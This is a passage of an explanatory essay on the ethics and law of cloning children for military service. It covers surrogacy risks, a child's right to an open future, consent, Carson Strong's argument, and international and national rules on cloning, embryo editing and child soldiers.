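On present evidence, cloning a person would be reckless. If it worked as well as it did in monkeys in 2019, an army would need 13 surrogate mothers for every child born, and more than two-thirds of the pregnancies would fail. Some children might be born ill and die within hours, as the rhesus infant did. A defender could argue that creating a child whose life is worth living can't have harmed her, because she would otherwise never have existed. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't address the risks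 to the surrogates, and it gives nobody a right to decide what the child does afterwards.

Better technique could remove the medical objection, but not the objection that the state had made a child for its own purposes. Parents also have children for reasons of their own, such as wanting someone to take over the farm, and most people don't think this wrongs the child if her parents love her anyway and let her become a musician. A military programme would give her less freedom to choose, because it would have spent 20 years and a great deal of money preparing her for one career. The people running it would probably see her becoming a musician as a failure.

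The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off important choices before a child is old enough to make them. An army could violate this right without giving the girl an order, for example by sending her to a military school, surrounding her with officers and telling her from the age of five about the famous woman whose genes she has. If she enlisted at 18, it would be hard to tell how freely she had chosen to, because she would have spent her childhood being prepared for it. This matters because soldiers' consent is a large part of what gives an army authority over them.

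She would still be a full legal person, as an identical twin is. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibits slavery in all its forms, and the Thirteenth Amendment prohibits it in the United States. No contract signed before her birth could bind her to a post, so an army that produced 20 clones might find that none of them wanted the job. A government that conscripts citizens could conscript her on the same terms as everyone else, but singling her out because of her genes would be hard to reconcile with equal treatment.

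Some philosophers defend reproductive cloning in other circumstances. Carson Strong argues on grounds of reproductive freedom that infertile, lesbian and gay couples could justifiably use cloning, with some genetic modification, to have a child related to both of them (BioEdge's *CLONING REPREHENSIBLE*). Critics object that a clone would not be genetically unique, and he replies that adding and deleting genes would make the child unique.

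Even if Strong is right, his argument doesn't help a state that wants supervisors. Reproductive freedom protects people who want to become parents from interference, above all by governments. A ministry wants staff, whom it can recruit, rather than a child to raise. A harder case is a couple who volunteer to raise a clone of a general for payment. Their freedom might cover having the child, but it could not cover promising the child's military service, because that choice would belong to the child. The same limit applies if a state pays parents to select or edit embryos for military ability.

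### What the law allows

On 8 March 2005, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration that asks states to ban every kind of human cloning as contrary to human dignity and the protection of human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 countries absent, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005). Britain and many others opposed the declaration because it made no explicit exception for cloning embryos for research, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, so their opposition did not amount to support for cloning babies.

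A 1998 Council of Europe protocol prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead, but it binds only the states that have ratified it. Britain and Germany have not, though both ban reproductive cloning in their own laws, as do France, Japan and Australia. China has also made it a crime since 2021 to implant a cloned or gene-edited human embryo in a woman. The change followed the case of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had produced the first gene-edited babies and went to prison for three years.

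The United States has no federal statute against reproductive cloning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claims authority over it, so anyone who tried would need the agency's permission, and some states, including California, ban it. Congress uses the annual budget law to stop the FDA from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports concern that startups might try to get this provision repealed, or offer embryo editing in countries with laxer laws. Choosing embryos by their predicted intelligence is legal in the United States.

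Unlike these rules, the law on child soldiers was written with armies in mind. An optional protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has ratified, forbids compulsory recruitment of anyone under 18 and requires states to do everything feasible to keep soldiers under 18 out of direct combat. It lets states accept volunteers at 16 or 17, but exempts schools run by the armed forces from the minimum age. A government could therefore obey the protocol and still educate a cloned child at a military school from an early age. Volunteers under 18 also need the informed consent of their parents or legal guardians, but if the state were the guardian of a child it had produced, it would be the one giving consent.
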